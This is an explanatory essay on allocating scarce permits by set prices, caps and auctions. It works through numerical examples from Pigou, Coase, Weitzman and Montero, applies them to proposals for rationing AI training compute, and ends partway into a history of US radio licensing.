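# Set Prices and Auctions for Allocating Scarce Permits and AI Training Compute

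## What it means to allocate a scarce right by price or by auction

Governments ration some activities by requiring a permit, which is a right to do a fixed amount of the activity. A radio licence lets a phone company transmit on certain frequencies. An emission allowance lets a power station release a tonne of carbon dioxide. Singapore requires a certificate to register a car and limits the number of certificates. Some proposals from 2026 would ration the computing power used for AI in the same way.

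A government that issues scarce permits must decide how many should exist and who should hold them. It can choose the holders by setting a price in advance and selling to whoever pays, or by holding an auction and letting the bids determine the price. It can also allocate permits without selling them, through hearings, lotteries or gifts.

### One hundred permits

Suppose the factories around a town burn a dirty fuel, and each tonne does $30 of damage to the lungs, laundry and walls of the people nearby. If the factories pay none of it, that $30 is an *external cost*, meaning harm to people outside an activity that whoever carries it out does not pay for. The idea comes from the Cambridge economist Arthur Pigou. His *The Economics of Welfare*, first published in 1920, describes someone who serves a paying customer and incidentally harms third parties, who cannot enforce compensation. The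 examples include a landowner whose game preserve sends rabbits onto the neighbour's fields, and motor cars that wear out the roads.

Pigou did not count every loss to other people as an external cost. When a better production method lowers prices, the owners of old machinery lose money, but their customers gain as much as the owners lose, so the loss is not an external cost. Some activities also produce benefits that nobody pays for, and Pigou thought scientific research was the most important of these.

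Left alone, the factories burn 160 tonnes a year. Each dollar added to the cost of burning a tonne makes them burn two tonnes less. The town now issues 100 permits, each good for one tonne, and forbids burning without one. The total number of permits for the period, 100, is the *cap*. If the permits were free, the factories would ask for 160. At $30 each they want 100, so $30 is the *clearing price*.

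A permit costs almost nothing to print, and before the cap existed nobody would have paid for one. Its whole $30 value comes from the cap. Economists call that value *scarcity rent*, and here it adds up to $3,000 a year. Somebody collects it under every method of allocation. The treasury does if the town sells the permits at the clearing price, and the factories do if the town gives them away.

In this example the clearing price equals the external cost only because the town happened to choose a cap of 100. With 60 permits the clearing price would be $50, while each tonne would still do $30 of damage. A clearing price measures how much buyers will pay for permits at a given cap, and it is evidence of the harm only if whoever chose the cap had already worked the harm out.

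Permits can be traded without a cap on the total. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026), a proposal for tradable allowances on AI computation, contrasts capped systems with credit programmes. Credit programmes give each company a baseline but do not limit the total, so overall emissions can keep growing.

### Two different things called a set price

Pigou's remedy for external costs was a tax, and he cited the British petrol duty, which paid for roads, as a partial example. Such a tax sets no cap. The town charges $30 a tonne, and anyone who pays may burn. The factories stop at 100 tonnes because further tonnes are worth less than $30 to them.

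So far the result is the same as with 100 permits. But if business picks up and the factories would burn 180 tonnes if burning were free, they burn 120 with the $30 charge. With the cap they still burn 100, and the clearing price rises to $40. A charge fixes the price and lets the quantity vary, while a cap does the reverse. Which does less damage when the authority has guessed wrong depends on how fast harm and demand change.

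People also use "set price" to mean a fixed initial price on a capped number of permits. For example, the town prints 100 permits and posts a price for them. Here is what happens under each arrangement at three prices, with demand back at its original level.

| Price per tonne | Charge with no cap | 100 permits at a fixed price |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | 120 tonnes burned | 100 sold, and buyers want 20 more |
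| $30 | 100 tonnes burned | 100 sold, nobody left waiting |
| $40 | 80 tonnes burned | 80 sold, 20 left over |

At $20 the cap holds, but the price no longer decides who gets a permit. The town needs another rule, usually a queue or a formula, and whoever gets a permit pays $20 for something worth $30. Across 100 permits, that moves $1,000 of scarcity rent from the treasury to the holders. At $40 the unsold permits are a real loss, because the factories give up 20 tonnes of burning that were worth more to them than the damage. The cap also no longer limits burning, so a fixed price above the clearing price works exactly like Pigou's tax.

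An authority must know the damage per tonne to set Pigou's tax well, whereas pricing capped permits well requires knowing what buyers would pay. Buyers know this better than any official and have good reason to understate it.

### Allocation without a price

In a hearing, applicants argue their merits before officials, who choose among them. A lottery draws winners at random from the eligible applicants. Free allocation gives out permits in proportion to past activity or to a benchmark, such as output multiplied by a standard emission rate. A queue serves applicants in the order they apply.

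Each of these methods leaves the scarcity rent with the recipients, so applicants will spend money to be chosen. They hire lawyers for the hearing or file extra entries in the lottery. If they expect the government to base shares on past activity, they may burn more fuel this year to get a larger one next year.

### How an auction finds the price

Suppose the town has three permits to sell and five factories want one each. A permit is worth $50 to factory A, $42 to B, $35 to C, $28 to D and $15 to E. Exactly three factories would buy at any price above $28 and up to $35, but the town does not know these numbers.

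In a *sealed-bid* auction, each factory submits one bid without seeing the others. In the simplest version, the three highest bidders get the permits and each pays its own bid. A factory that bids its full value gains nothing by winning, since A would pay $50 for a permit worth $50 to it. Each factory therefore tries to guess the lowest bid that will still win, and it can guess wrong. If C bids $26 in the hope of a bargain and D bids $27, D gets a permit that was worth $7 more to C.

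A *uniform-price* auction usually collects sealed bids too, but it charges every winner the same amount, such as the highest losing bid. If all five factories bid honestly, A, B and C win and pay $28 each. Each factory now does best by bidding honestly, because its bid affects whether it wins but not what it pays if it wins.

That stops being true once a bidder wants several permits. Suppose A also wants a second one, worth $40 to it. If everyone bids honestly, A wins two permits and B wins one. The highest losing bid is C's $35, so A pays $70 for permits it values at $90, a gain of $20. If A pretends to want only one, C wins the third permit, the price falls to $28, and A gains $22, so A does better by asking for less. The town collects $84 instead of $105, and C gets a permit that was worth more to A.

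In an *ascending clock* auction, the auctioneer calls a price, bidders state the quantity they want, and the price rises until the total no longer exceeds the supply. If the clock starts at $10 and rises a dollar at a time, E drops out at $16 and D at $29, and the remaining three buy at $29. Bidders can see their rivals stay or leave, which helps when nobody is sure what a permit is worth. But this also makes it easier for a few familiar rivals to signal to each other and stop the bidding early.

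The auctioneer can add a set price to the auction by choosing a *reserve price*, the lowest price it will accept. With a reserve of $40, A and B buy and the third permit stays unsold. If the town sets the reserve at $30, its estimate of the external cost, every factory that buys a permit pays at least that much, even if bidding is weak.

### Resale, and why the first allocation might not matter

How permits are first allocated may matter little, because holders can trade them afterwards. The economist Ronald Coase made this argument for broadcasting frequencies in 1959 and in general form in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), where he imagined a cattle-raiser whose animals trample a neighbour's crops. Adding a third steer to a herd of two destroys another $3 of crops. If the law makes the cattle-raiser pay for damage, the third steer costs him $3 in compensation. If it doesn't, the farmer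 will offer up to $3 to keep the herd at two, and a cattle-raiser who keeps the third steer gives up that money. The third steer costs him $3 either way, so the herd ends up the same size and the law changes only who pays whom.

The same reasoning applies to permits. Suppose a lottery gives permits to C, D and E, but not to A or B. E's permit is worth $15 to E and $50 to A, so both gain from a sale at any price in between. B can buy D's permit in the same way. When trading stops, A, B and C hold the permits, as they would after a well-run auction, but the money from the sales has gone to D and E.

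Coase also used the example to argue against Pigou's tax. Protecting the farmer hurts the cattle-raiser, and sometimes the cheapest remedy is for the farmer to leave a strip of land unplanted. If the neighbours don't bargain, a tax equal to the damage can fail to bring about that remedy.

The result became known as the Coase theorem. Medema (2020), in *The Coase Theorem at Sixty*, found dozens of inconsistent versions and offered one that is logically sound. In that version, if the parties are rational and transactions cost nothing, the outcome is efficient whoever holds the rights at the start. For the outcome also to be the same whoever starts with the rights, a party's wealth must, roughly, not affect how much it will pay. This condition would fail if a small firm refused $50 for a permit it had received free but could not raise $50 to buy one.

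The obvious weak point is trading costs, which Coase listed as finding someone to deal with, negotiating, drawing up the contract, and checking that the other side keeps to it. If D holds a permit that C values at $7 more than D does, and a sale would cost $10 in legal fees and approvals, D keeps it. Coase said that in such conditions the initial allocation does affect efficiency. People who cite him to show that the first allocation is unimportant nearly reverse his emphasis. According to Medema, about two-thirds of the article deals with a world where coordination is costly, and the costless case was a convenient fiction for exposing a flaw in the Pigouvian approach.

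Resale also depends on clear rights, because buyers will not pay full value for a permit if they cannot tell how long it lasts or whether the next government will honour it.

It also requires that no one have market power. If A and C sell to the same customers, A may outbid C for a permit it never intends to use, to keep C from producing. Resale still moves the permit to whoever will pay most, but part of what A pays for is the chance to charge those customers more. If bargaining were costless, the customers could jointly pay A to give up the permit, but in practice they can't.

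### Why anyone would ration training compute

*Training compute* is the computation used to make an AI model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Running the finished model to produce answers is called *inference*. Nobody rations training compute the way the town rations fuel. The case for doing so is that the largest training runs may do enormous harm to others, up to and including human extinction, and that computing hardware is easier to control than any other input to AI.

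*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains why governments can control access to AI chips. Data, algorithms and finished models are easy to copy, but chips are physical objects, so a government can keep them from a particular user. It can also measure what they do and detect large clusters of them by their size and power consumption. Very few companies make them. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) estimates that the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million chips by late 2025, and that TSMC made nearly all of the leading-edge ones. Three companies make most of the specialised memory, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Ownership is also concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025,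 up from 63% in early 2024.

The count is incomplete. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that researchers have traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to an owning company, but that a catalogue of large data centres locates only 15%. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. (An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip.) Better algorithms also keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability, and some powerful models took relatively little compute to train. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* (Heim, Anderljung and colleagues) gives the example of AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein shapes and took less than 10²³ operations to train, about a hundredth of what GPT-4 took.

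In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and pause the most advanced AI development. Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026) reported that the heads of two leading AI companies told the UN Security Council the same day that they were willing to slow down. President Trump had rejected international AI regulation at the UN a day earlier.

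The most detailed plan is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards superintelligence as a likely cause of extinction. It would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval for those above 10²² FLOP, and forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored site. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably spot only data centres with at least about 10,000 H100s, so enforcing the 16-chip limit would depend heavily on sales records, inspections and informants.

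A ban on AI training above a compute threshold leaves nothing to allocate, because the same limit applies to everyone. A government has to decide who gets what only when it limits the total. In "Plan A", a scenario by Larsen and colleagues quoted in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), countries would cap their total production of computing hardware and robots, sell the permits to the highest bidder and let holders trade them freely.

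Such a permit would cover hardware, which is a rough proxy for training. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between inference and research and development, and that in 2024 most of its research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. A cap on chips would limit inference, experiments and final training runs alike. A cap on training FLOP would leave inference alone, but would need inspectors who can distinguish training from inference.

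The likely buyers are few. Epoch AI estimates that in December 2025 OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI lab 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. These companies compete for the same customers, so each has an interest in how much compute the others can get. The absence of market power looks like the hardest condition of Coase's argument to meet here.

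## How accurate a set price has to be

Every tonne of fuel in the town did $30 of damage, so the right price for a permit was $30 however many permits the factories wanted. But the harm from each extra unit often depends on the total. The tenth lorry on a road delays almost nobody, while the thousandth delays everyone behind it. When the harm from each extra unit rises with the total, a regulator has to know something about demand even to set Pigou's tax.

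Suppose a government sells permits, with all prices, values and losses measured in $ million. Buyers value the Qth permit at 200 − Q, so the first is worth almost 200 and each further one is worth 1 less. Use of the Qth permit causes 40 + 0.6Q of harm to outsiders, which is its external cost. The 100th permit's value and external cost both equal 100. Together, the first 100 permits are worth 15,000 to their holders and cause 7,000 of harm, so the net gain is 8,000, the most that any number of permits can give.

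### A wrong price with no cap

Suppose the government sets no cap and charges 80. Buyers take 120 permits, 20 more than the best number. The last permit is worth 80 and does 112 of harm, so its harm exceeds its value by 32. This gap grows evenly from about zero to 32 across the 20 extra permits, so it averages 16 and the total loss is 320. A price of 120 also loses 320, because buyers then take only 80 permits and give up 20 that were worth more than the harm they would have caused.

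To generalise, let b be the fall in value from one permit to the next (here 1), d the rise in external cost (here 0.6), and e the error in the price. A price that is off by e sells e/b permits too many or too few. The gap between value and external cost widens by b + d with each of those permits, so at the last one it is (b + d)(e/b). The loss is a triangle with that height and a base of e/b:

loss = ½(b + d)(e/b)²

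Setting the price at 90 causes a loss of 80, which is 1% of the net gain and a quarter of the loss at a price of 80, because the formula squares the error. The slope of demand matters even more. The table compares three demand curves that all pass through the same best point, 100 permits at a price of 100.

| Fall in value per permit (b) | Permits sold at a price of 80 | Loss | Price error that loses 80 |
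|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 105 | 57.5 | 23.6 |
| 1 | 120 | 320 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 180 | 2,720 | 3.4 |

In the bottom row, demand is elastic, meaning a small change in price changes the quantity demanded a lot. Many buyers value a permit at a little under 100, so they will all buy if the price is slightly too low. A regulator there has to be within about 3.4% of the right price to do as well as a regulator in the top row who is off by almost 24%.

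The economist Martin Weitzman argued in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) that, in principle, a regulator needs exactly the same information to work out the right price as the right quantity. This contradicts the common claim that a regulator who sets prices doesn't have to know much. In the example, both numbers come from solving the same equation.

### A wrong price on a capped number of permits

Suppose the government issues 100 permits at a price of 80, and each buyer wants one. There are 120 people who value a permit above 80. If a random draw picks 100 of them and the winners cannot resell, the average winner values a permit at 140, halfway between 80 and 200. The 100 people who value permits most would have averaged 150. The draw therefore loses 10 per permit, or 1,000 in total, even though the number of permits is right. With no cap, the same price would cause a loss of only 320.

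When the price error is small, the draw's loss is even larger relative to that of the uncapped price. The draw loses half the price error on every permit, whatever the slope of demand. A flatter demand curve brings in more applicants, but they value permits almost as highly as the people they displace. At a price of 95, the draw loses 250 and the uncapped price loses 20.

With frictionless resale the loss disappears, because the 100 buyers who value the permits most end up with them whoever wins the draw. But the winners pay 80 each for permits with a market price of 100, so together they gain 2,000 that an auction would have raised for the treasury. Resale also gives someone who values a permit at only 10 a good reason to enter the draw, so the number of applicants could rise from 120 to thousands.

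Resale is harmless to outsiders only if a permit does the same damage whoever uses it. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* extends Weitzman's analysis to goods that are not perfect substitutes and finds that, for such goods, fixed quantities can be more efficient than tradable ones. For example, if factories on one lake buy up the permits for another, unconnected lake, total pollution stays the same, but their lake may get far more than anyone planned.

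If the posted price is 120, the government sells 80 permits and loses 320. Resale can't help, because nobody holds the other 20. So a regulator who is unsure of the clearing price should err on the low side if permits will trade easily, even though this gives away money, and on the high side if they won't. *Rationed price controls and "prices versus quantities"* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion about permits that won't trade easily. In an example with inefficient rationing, the best set price is always above the price at which the regulator expects demand and supply to meet.

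### Demand changes after the regulator has chosen

A price or cap that is exactly right when the regulator sets it can be wrong a year later because demand has changed. Suppose demand rises by 40, so that the Qth permit is now worth 240 − Q. The best number of permits becomes 125. If the regulator has set a price of 100 with no cap, buyers take 140 permits, which is 15 too many, and the loss is 180. If it has instead set a cap of 100 permits, the number is 25 too low and the loss is larger, at 500.

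If the external cost is instead steep, with a slope of 4 through the same starting point, the best number of permits after the same rise in demand is 108. The set price again sells 140 permits and loses 2,560, while the cap is 8 permits short and loses 160.

Weitzman worked out the general rule. His planner wants a firm to produce something good, such as clean air, at a cost the planner does not know exactly. It can name a price or order a quantity, and has to live with the choice for a while. A permit saves its holder the cost of cleaning up, so his cost curve plays the part of the demand curve here. In this section's notation, with s for the shift in demand, the steps are:

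1. The best number of permits changes by s/(b + d), since buyers value permits more but extra permits do more harm.
2. A cap changes by nothing, so it misses by the whole of s/(b + d) and loses s²/(2(b + d)).
3. With a set price, the number changes by s/b. It overshoots by s/b − s/(b + d), which equals sd/(b(b + d)), and the loss is s²d²/(2b²(b + d)).
4. Subtracting the price's loss from the cap's gives the advantage of the price: s²(b − d)/(2b²).

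With the original numbers, this is 1,600 × 0.4/2 = 320, the difference between 500 and 180. With the steep external cost, it is −2,400. A fall in demand gives the same result as a rise, so for an uncertain shift that averages zero, s² becomes its variance. The sign depends only on which curve is steeper, so a set price is better if value falls faster than harm rises, and a cap is better if harm rises faster.

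Weitzman's examples of steep curves are thresholds, such as the pollution level at which a river becomes unfit for swimming. He also imagined an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of aircraft. Ordering airlines to supply them would be inefficient, because some could do it more cheaply than others, but offering a price and waiting to see how many planes turned up would be worse, because too few would mean disaster.

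The formula also shows that the advantage of a cap grows without limit as b shrinks towards zero. With b at 0.25 and the original external cost, a rise of 40 in demand costs about 5,420 under the set price and about 940 under the cap. A price wins by a huge margin only if both curves are almost flat and the external cost is the flatter of the two. Weitzman concluded that planners who don't know the slopes will often prefer caps because they are the safer way to avoid very bad mistakes. He also showed that uncertainty about how strongly producers respond to a price favours caps.

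Weitzman's comparison overstates the advantage of prices in one respect. When there are many producers, his planner gives each one a separate order, so some produce at high cost what others could have produced cheaply. A single price avoids this, and Weitzman found that the advantage of prices increases with the number of independent producers. But trading in permits also creates a single price for everyone, so this part of the advantage disappears when permit holders can trade.

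All of this assumes that the curves are straight lines and that errors shift a whole curve up or down. *Losses from effluent taxes and quotas under uncertainty* (1984) identifies these as key assumptions in the early papers and replaces them with curves estimated from data and errors that scale with cost. The straight-line formula works best for changes small enough that the slopes stay roughly the same.

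For many years economists used the rule to argue for carbon taxes. Carbon dioxide can stay in the atmosphere for more than a century, so one year's emissions hardly change the total, and each tonne emitted that year does about the same harm. In the example, d would be close to zero. With a flat external cost of 100, a set price of 100 sells exactly the right number of permits after demand rises, 140, while the cap loses 800. Newell and Pizer favoured prices for this reason in *Regulating Stock Externalities Under Uncertainty*, although they noted that cost shocks lasting from year to year strengthen the case for quantities. Parsons and Taschini (2011) made a sharper distinction in *The Role of Stocks & Shocks Concepts in the Debate Over Price vs. Quantity*, favouring a price when shocks are temporary and a cap when they are permanent. After a permanent rise in demand, an unchanged price allows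 extra emissions every year, and these eventually add up.

### Harm and demand can move together

Suppose external cost is 40 higher than the regulator expected, while demand is unchanged. The best number of permits falls to 75, but a price of 100 and a cap of 100 both leave 100 in use, and both lose 500. Misjudging the harm can cause large losses, but they are the same under either method. Adar and Griffin (1976), in *Uncertainty and the Choice of Pollution Control Instruments*, also found that taxes, standards and auctioned rights are equally good when only the harm is uncertain.

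This stops being true if harm and demand tend to move together. A hot, windless day raises the demand for electricity and also traps smoke near the ground, so power stations need more permits just when the pollution each permit allows does more damage. Weitzman covered this case in a footnote. Economists largely overlooked it until Stavins (1996) took it up two decades later in *Correlated Uncertainty and Policy Instrument Choice*, according to Bennear (2024) in *Robert N. Stavins (1948–)*.

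In the example, suppose demand rises by 40 and look at what happens as external cost changes too.

| Change in external cost | Best number of permits | Loss with a price of 100 | Loss with a cap of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls by 40 | 150 | 80 | 2,000 |
| None | 125 | 180 | 500 |
| Rises by 8 | 120 | 320 | 320 |
| Rises by 40 | 100 | 1,280 | 0 |

In the last row, buyers want more permits and each permit does more harm, so the right number is still 100. The cap happens to be exactly right, and the set price sells 40 permits too many. If t is the rise in external cost, the set price's advantage over the cap becomes s²(b − d)/(2b²) − st/b. A rise in external cost of only 8, a fifth of the rise in demand, cancels the original advantage of 320.

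Stavins found that, with plausible numbers, a correlation between demand and harm can change the recommendation from a price to a cap, and that the opposite change is less likely. This may apply to carbon. In a survey for Kotchen, Stock and Wolfram's *Environmental and Energy Policy and the Economy* (2020), he describes a 2018 analysis by Karp and Traeger. Better clean technology lasts, so it lowers the cost of cutting emissions both now and later. Lower costs now reduce the demand for permits. Lower costs later lead governments to cut more, so today's emissions do less harm because less accumulates on top of them. Demand and harm therefore fall together, which favours a cap. Karp and Traeger found caps superior in many cases, but Stavins treats the choice for carbon as an open empirical question.

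A regulator may not know how demand and harm are related. Kang (2026), also titled *Prices vs. Quantities*, assumes that the regulator knows the distribution of costs and the average harm but nothing about how the two are connected, and that it wants the best result in the worst case. The regulator can use any payment schedule, but the best one is a fixed quantity. This holds even when harm is the same at every quantity, which is the case where Weitzman's rule most favours a price.

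In the example, suppose the external cost averages 100 per permit and demand is equally likely to rise or fall by 40 permits. At a price of 100, buyers take either 140 permits or 60. If the harm per permit is unrelated to demand, the price beats a cap of 100 permits by 800 on average. But suppose each permit does 200 of harm when demand is high and none when it is low. The average harm per permit is still 100, and the cap still does 10,000 of harm on average, but the price now does 4,000 more than that and ends up 3,200 behind the cap overall.

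If the regulator knows that harm tends to be lower when demand is high, the result reverses, and a charge equal to the average harm is best. The same logic applies to differences between buyers. Kang's regulator should use a uniform tax if it knows that the buyers who want permits most do less harm per permit, and should limit how much each buyer can have if it doesn't know whether they do. Kang acknowledges that this advice is for a regulator that wants a guarantee. One with good reason to think the bad pattern unlikely would be giving up 800 on average to protect against it.

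### An auction finds the price but not the cap

If the government auctions 100 permits, it doesn't need to estimate demand. The bids set the clearing price, which is 100, or 140 if demand rises by 40. This removes the risk of posting the wrong price for a capped number of permits, but not the risk of choosing the wrong cap. An auction of 60 permits clears at 140, and an auction of 140 permits clears at 60. Either auction results in a loss of 1,280, even though all the permits are sold and go to the buyers who value them most.

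A regulator can judge the cap from the clearing price only if it knows the external cost. When 60 permits clear at a price of 140 and the last one causes only 76 of harm, the cap is too tight.

Adding a fee for the external cost doesn't necessarily correct a bad cap. Suppose the government auctions 100 permits and also charges every holder a fee of 40. Each buyer then bids 40 less, so one who would have bid up to 100 now bids up to 60. The same 100 buyers win and use just as many permits. The clearing price falls from 100 to 60, and the treasury still collects 10,000 in total. If the government had given the permits away, the fee would take 4,000 from the recipients, but it still wouldn't change the harm.

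A uniform fee reduces the number of permits in use only if the auction has a reserve price or the fee is large enough (here, more than 100) to stop the cap from binding. With a reserve price of 80 and a fee of 40, buyers must value a permit at 120 or more, so the government sells only 80 permits. Kotchen and colleagues' volume makes the same point about carbon caps, under which extra climate regulations lower the permit price and move emissions elsewhere but don't cut the total unless a price floor binds. A fee that differs between holders, however, can change who wins the permits.

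### Combining a cap with a floor and a ceiling

Weitzman compared one price with one quantity because both are simple and familiar, and he admitted there was no deeper reason to consider only those two options. Roberts and Spence (1976) combined them in *Effluent charges and licenses under uncertainty*. In a simple version, the government issues a set number of permits, sells extra ones to anyone who will pay a *ceiling* price, and buys permits back, or withholds them from the auction, at a *floor* price.

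In this example, the government combines a cap of 100 permits with a price floor of 85 and a price ceiling of 115. If demand rises by 40, the clearing price under the cap alone would be 140, so the government sells extra permits at 115 until buyers hold 125. If demand falls by 40, the clearing price under the cap alone would be 60, so the government buys permits back at 85 until 75 remain. In both cases, buyers end up with exactly the right number of permits. A fixed price would have lost 180 in each case, and a fixed cap would have lost 500.

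The stepped schedule works this well only because the government knew that demand would move by 40. If demand rises by 20, buyers hold 105 permits when 112.5 would be best, and the loss is 45, the same as with a set price of 100 and well below the cap's 125. More steps would help. With very many, the government in effect offers the Qth permit at 40 + 0.6Q, and buyers stop where value equals external cost, whatever demand turns out to be. In *The Relative Merits of Carbon Pricing Instruments* (2022), Stavins later described taxes and tradable caps as points on a continuum of designs, and stepped schedules lie between them.

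With a schedule like this, the regulator doesn't have to estimate demand, but it still has to know the external cost curve. If the schedule has only one floor and one ceiling, the regulator also needs a rough idea of how far demand might move. Correlation between demand and external cost is again a problem. If external cost rises by 40 along with demand, the ceiling lets buyers have 125 permits when the right number is still 100, and the loss is 500. *A Note on Correlated Uncertainty and Hybrid Environmental Policies* (Stranlund, 2015) shows that correlation changes how such combinations should be designed and how well they perform.

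A price ceiling only works if the government can and will issue more permits than the cap. If it has promised never to issue more than 100, or if no more physically exist, a ceiling of 115 is just a set price below the clearing price, and buyers have to queue. A price floor doesn't have this problem, because a government can always withhold permits.

A price floor and ceiling also reduce the harm from firms' mistakes in predicting prices, and some carbon markets have adopted them for this reason. Firms that must plan around a future clearing price will sometimes guess it wrong and spend too much or too little on cutting emissions. *The Welfare Implications of Carbon Price Certainty* (Aldy and Armitage, 2022) adds these mistakes to Weitzman's framework, where they count in favour of a set price.

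### Auctions that make honest bidding pay

So far every buyer in this example has been too small to affect the price. A large buyer can gain by asking for fewer permits, as factory A did in the town's auction. In the extreme case, a single company has the whole demand of 200 − Q, and the government sells along the schedule 40 + 0.6Q, charging the same price for every permit. If the company bids honestly, it buys 100 permits at 100 each. It gains more by asking for about 73, which lowers the price to about 84, but society loses about 595.

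Evan Kwerel proposed one remedy in 1977. Firms report how much they value permits, and the regulator uses the reports to choose both the number of permits and a price at which it will buy back unused ones. If firms exaggerate, they raise the buy-back price and with it the market price they all pay. If they understate, permits become scarce and the price also rises. Firms therefore do best by reporting truthfully, provided that they buy all their permits in a competitive market. *A Simple Auction Mechanism for the Optimal Allocation of the Commons* (Montero, 2006) shows that firms that receive permits free exaggerate as much as they can, so that they can sell the surplus to the government. It also shows that firms that buy in an ordinary uniform-price auction have reason to hold back their bids, so the auction may not produce the competitive price that the scheme relies on.

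Montero's own auction, published in final form in 2008, returns part of the money:

1. Each firm submits a sealed schedule showing how many permits it would buy at each price.
2. The regulator treats the external cost curve as its supply curve. For each firm, it subtracts what all the other firms asked for, which leaves the supply available to that firm.
3. The firm gets the number of permits at which its own schedule meets this remaining supply, and pays the price at that point for each of them.
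4. The regulator then pays back enough that the firm's total payment equals the area under its remaining supply curve.

That area is the damage the firm does to everyone else: the harm to the public from any extra permits plus the value to rival firms of the permits they lose. A firm that pays this amount has no reason to exaggerate or understate, whatever the others do. In the single-company case, the firm buys 100 permits for 10,000 and gets 3,000 back. Its net payment of 7,000 equals the total harm, so asking for fewer permits no longer helps it.

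The refunds shrink quickly as the number of firms grows. If five equal firms share the demand in the example, each buys 20 permits for 2,000 and gets back about 81, or 4%. In Montero's illustration, where value and harm have equal slopes, the refund is 10% with three firms and 2.6% with ten.

Collusion doesn't change the number of permits either. A cartel's most profitable plan is to have one member submit the group's true combined demand while the rest don't bid. In the example, the five firms would still end up with 100 permits, but together they would pay the treasury 7,000 instead of about 9,600.

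If the cap is fixed, the same payment rule still gets several competing firms to bid honestly, but their bids decide only who holds the permits. The regulator needs its own estimate of the harm to choose how many permits to issue. If it underestimates the external cost by 20 at every quantity, it will issue 112.5 permits, at a loss of 125, even when every firm bids honestly. The firms can't correct the estimate, because their bids show only what permits are worth to them. The harm from an AI training run would be harder to estimate than the harm from a tonne of smoke.

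The basic version also assumes that a firm cares only about its own permits and the price. *An Auction Mechanism for the Commons* discusses extending it to firms that impose costs on each other and, separately, to permits that holders cannot resell.

Kennedy, Laplante and Whittinton (2010), in *Simple Pricing Schemes for Pollution Control with Asymmetric Information*, observe that such designs are rare in practice, and study simpler price schedules instead. Their best schedule is steeper when the regulator is less sure of firms' overall costs, and flatter when firms differ more in ways the regulator can see. This is because a steep schedule charges firms different prices for their last unit of pollution, so some cut back at high cost while others could do it cheaply.

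## US radio licences, from hearings and lotteries to auctions

The United States gave radio licences away for 67 years before it sold any. In the early 1920s, the first station to use a frequency could generally keep it. In 1926 a court ruled that the government had no legal basis for restricting licences, and chaos followed on the air. The Radio Act of 1927 declared the spectrum (the range of radio frequencies) a public resource and required regulators to license whoever would best serve the public interest. Since 1934 the regulator has been the Federal Communications Commission (FCC).

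When several applicants wanted the same licence, the FCC held a comparative hearing, where outsiders could also give evidence for or against each applicant. If several applicants met the standard, the FCC had to choose between them on small differences, and critics thought many of its choices were arbitrary or political. Hazlett, Porter and Smith (2009), in *Radio Spectrum and the Disruptive Clarity of Ronald Coase*, recount that Lyndon Johnson, then a congressman, befriended the FCC's chairman and staff and secured under-priced stations for his wife. Hearings were also slow, taking an average of 720 days from application to award, according to FCC figures in Gregson's *Spectrum Auctions Work, FCC Tells Congress in 42-Page Report*.

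### Coase's case for selling frequencies

In 1951, Leo Herzel, a law student, proposed auctioning frequencies after reading a socialist economist's book on how a planned economy could use prices. Coase made the case more fully in *The Federal Communications Commission* (1959). The Supreme Court had reasoned that the government had to control who used the air because only a limited number of stations could operate without interfering with each other. Coase replied that land, labour and capital are also scarce, and markets allocate them.

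Coase separated the question of how a frequency may be used from who gets to use it. The government could keep fixing each station's power, location and purpose and still sell the licence to the highest bidder. But he also wanted to let licence holders share, divide and combine their rights. Neighbouring stations could then bargain over interference, like the farmer and cattle-raiser in his later example, who bargain over trampled crops. He thought the aim should be to get the most value from the spectrum, even if that meant some interference.

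Critics said that nobody could define property in radio waves, because a weak signal can interfere with another hundreds of miles away. Coase pointed out that owners were already selling stations along with their licences. Others feared that the highest bidders would neglect local news and education. Coase answered that the government could attach the same conditions to a licence it sold as to one it gave away, and bidders would pay less for it. Dallas Smythe, a former FCC chief economist, objected that markets would work only if competition in the industry was close to perfect. Coase replied that official allocation also costs money, misallocates frequencies and can encourage monopoly, so the comparison was between two imperfect systems.

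These answers persuaded few people in Washington. When Coase testified at the FCC in 1959, a commissioner's first question was whether the proposal was "all a big joke". The Rand Corporation commissioned a detailed plan from him and two colleagues in 1962, then withheld it until 1995 because of its political implications.

Hazlett (1995), in *Assigning Property Rights to Radio Spectrum Users*, argues that free licences suited politicians. The Constitution limited what they could openly demand of broadcasters, but a station with a valuable free licence had good reason to keep politicians happy. This would explain why Congress first stopped using hearings for mobile phone licences, where there are no programmes to influence, but kept them for broadcasting. Lobbying by broadcasters, who did not want to pay for licences, would also explain it.

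### The lotteries and what resale cost

To license the first mobile phone networks, the FCC divided the country into 734 areas and offered two licences in each. Hearings for the 30 largest markets took more than two years. The FCC had asked for permission to hold auctions, but Congress allowed only lotteries, which the FCC used for the remaining areas from 1984 to 1989.

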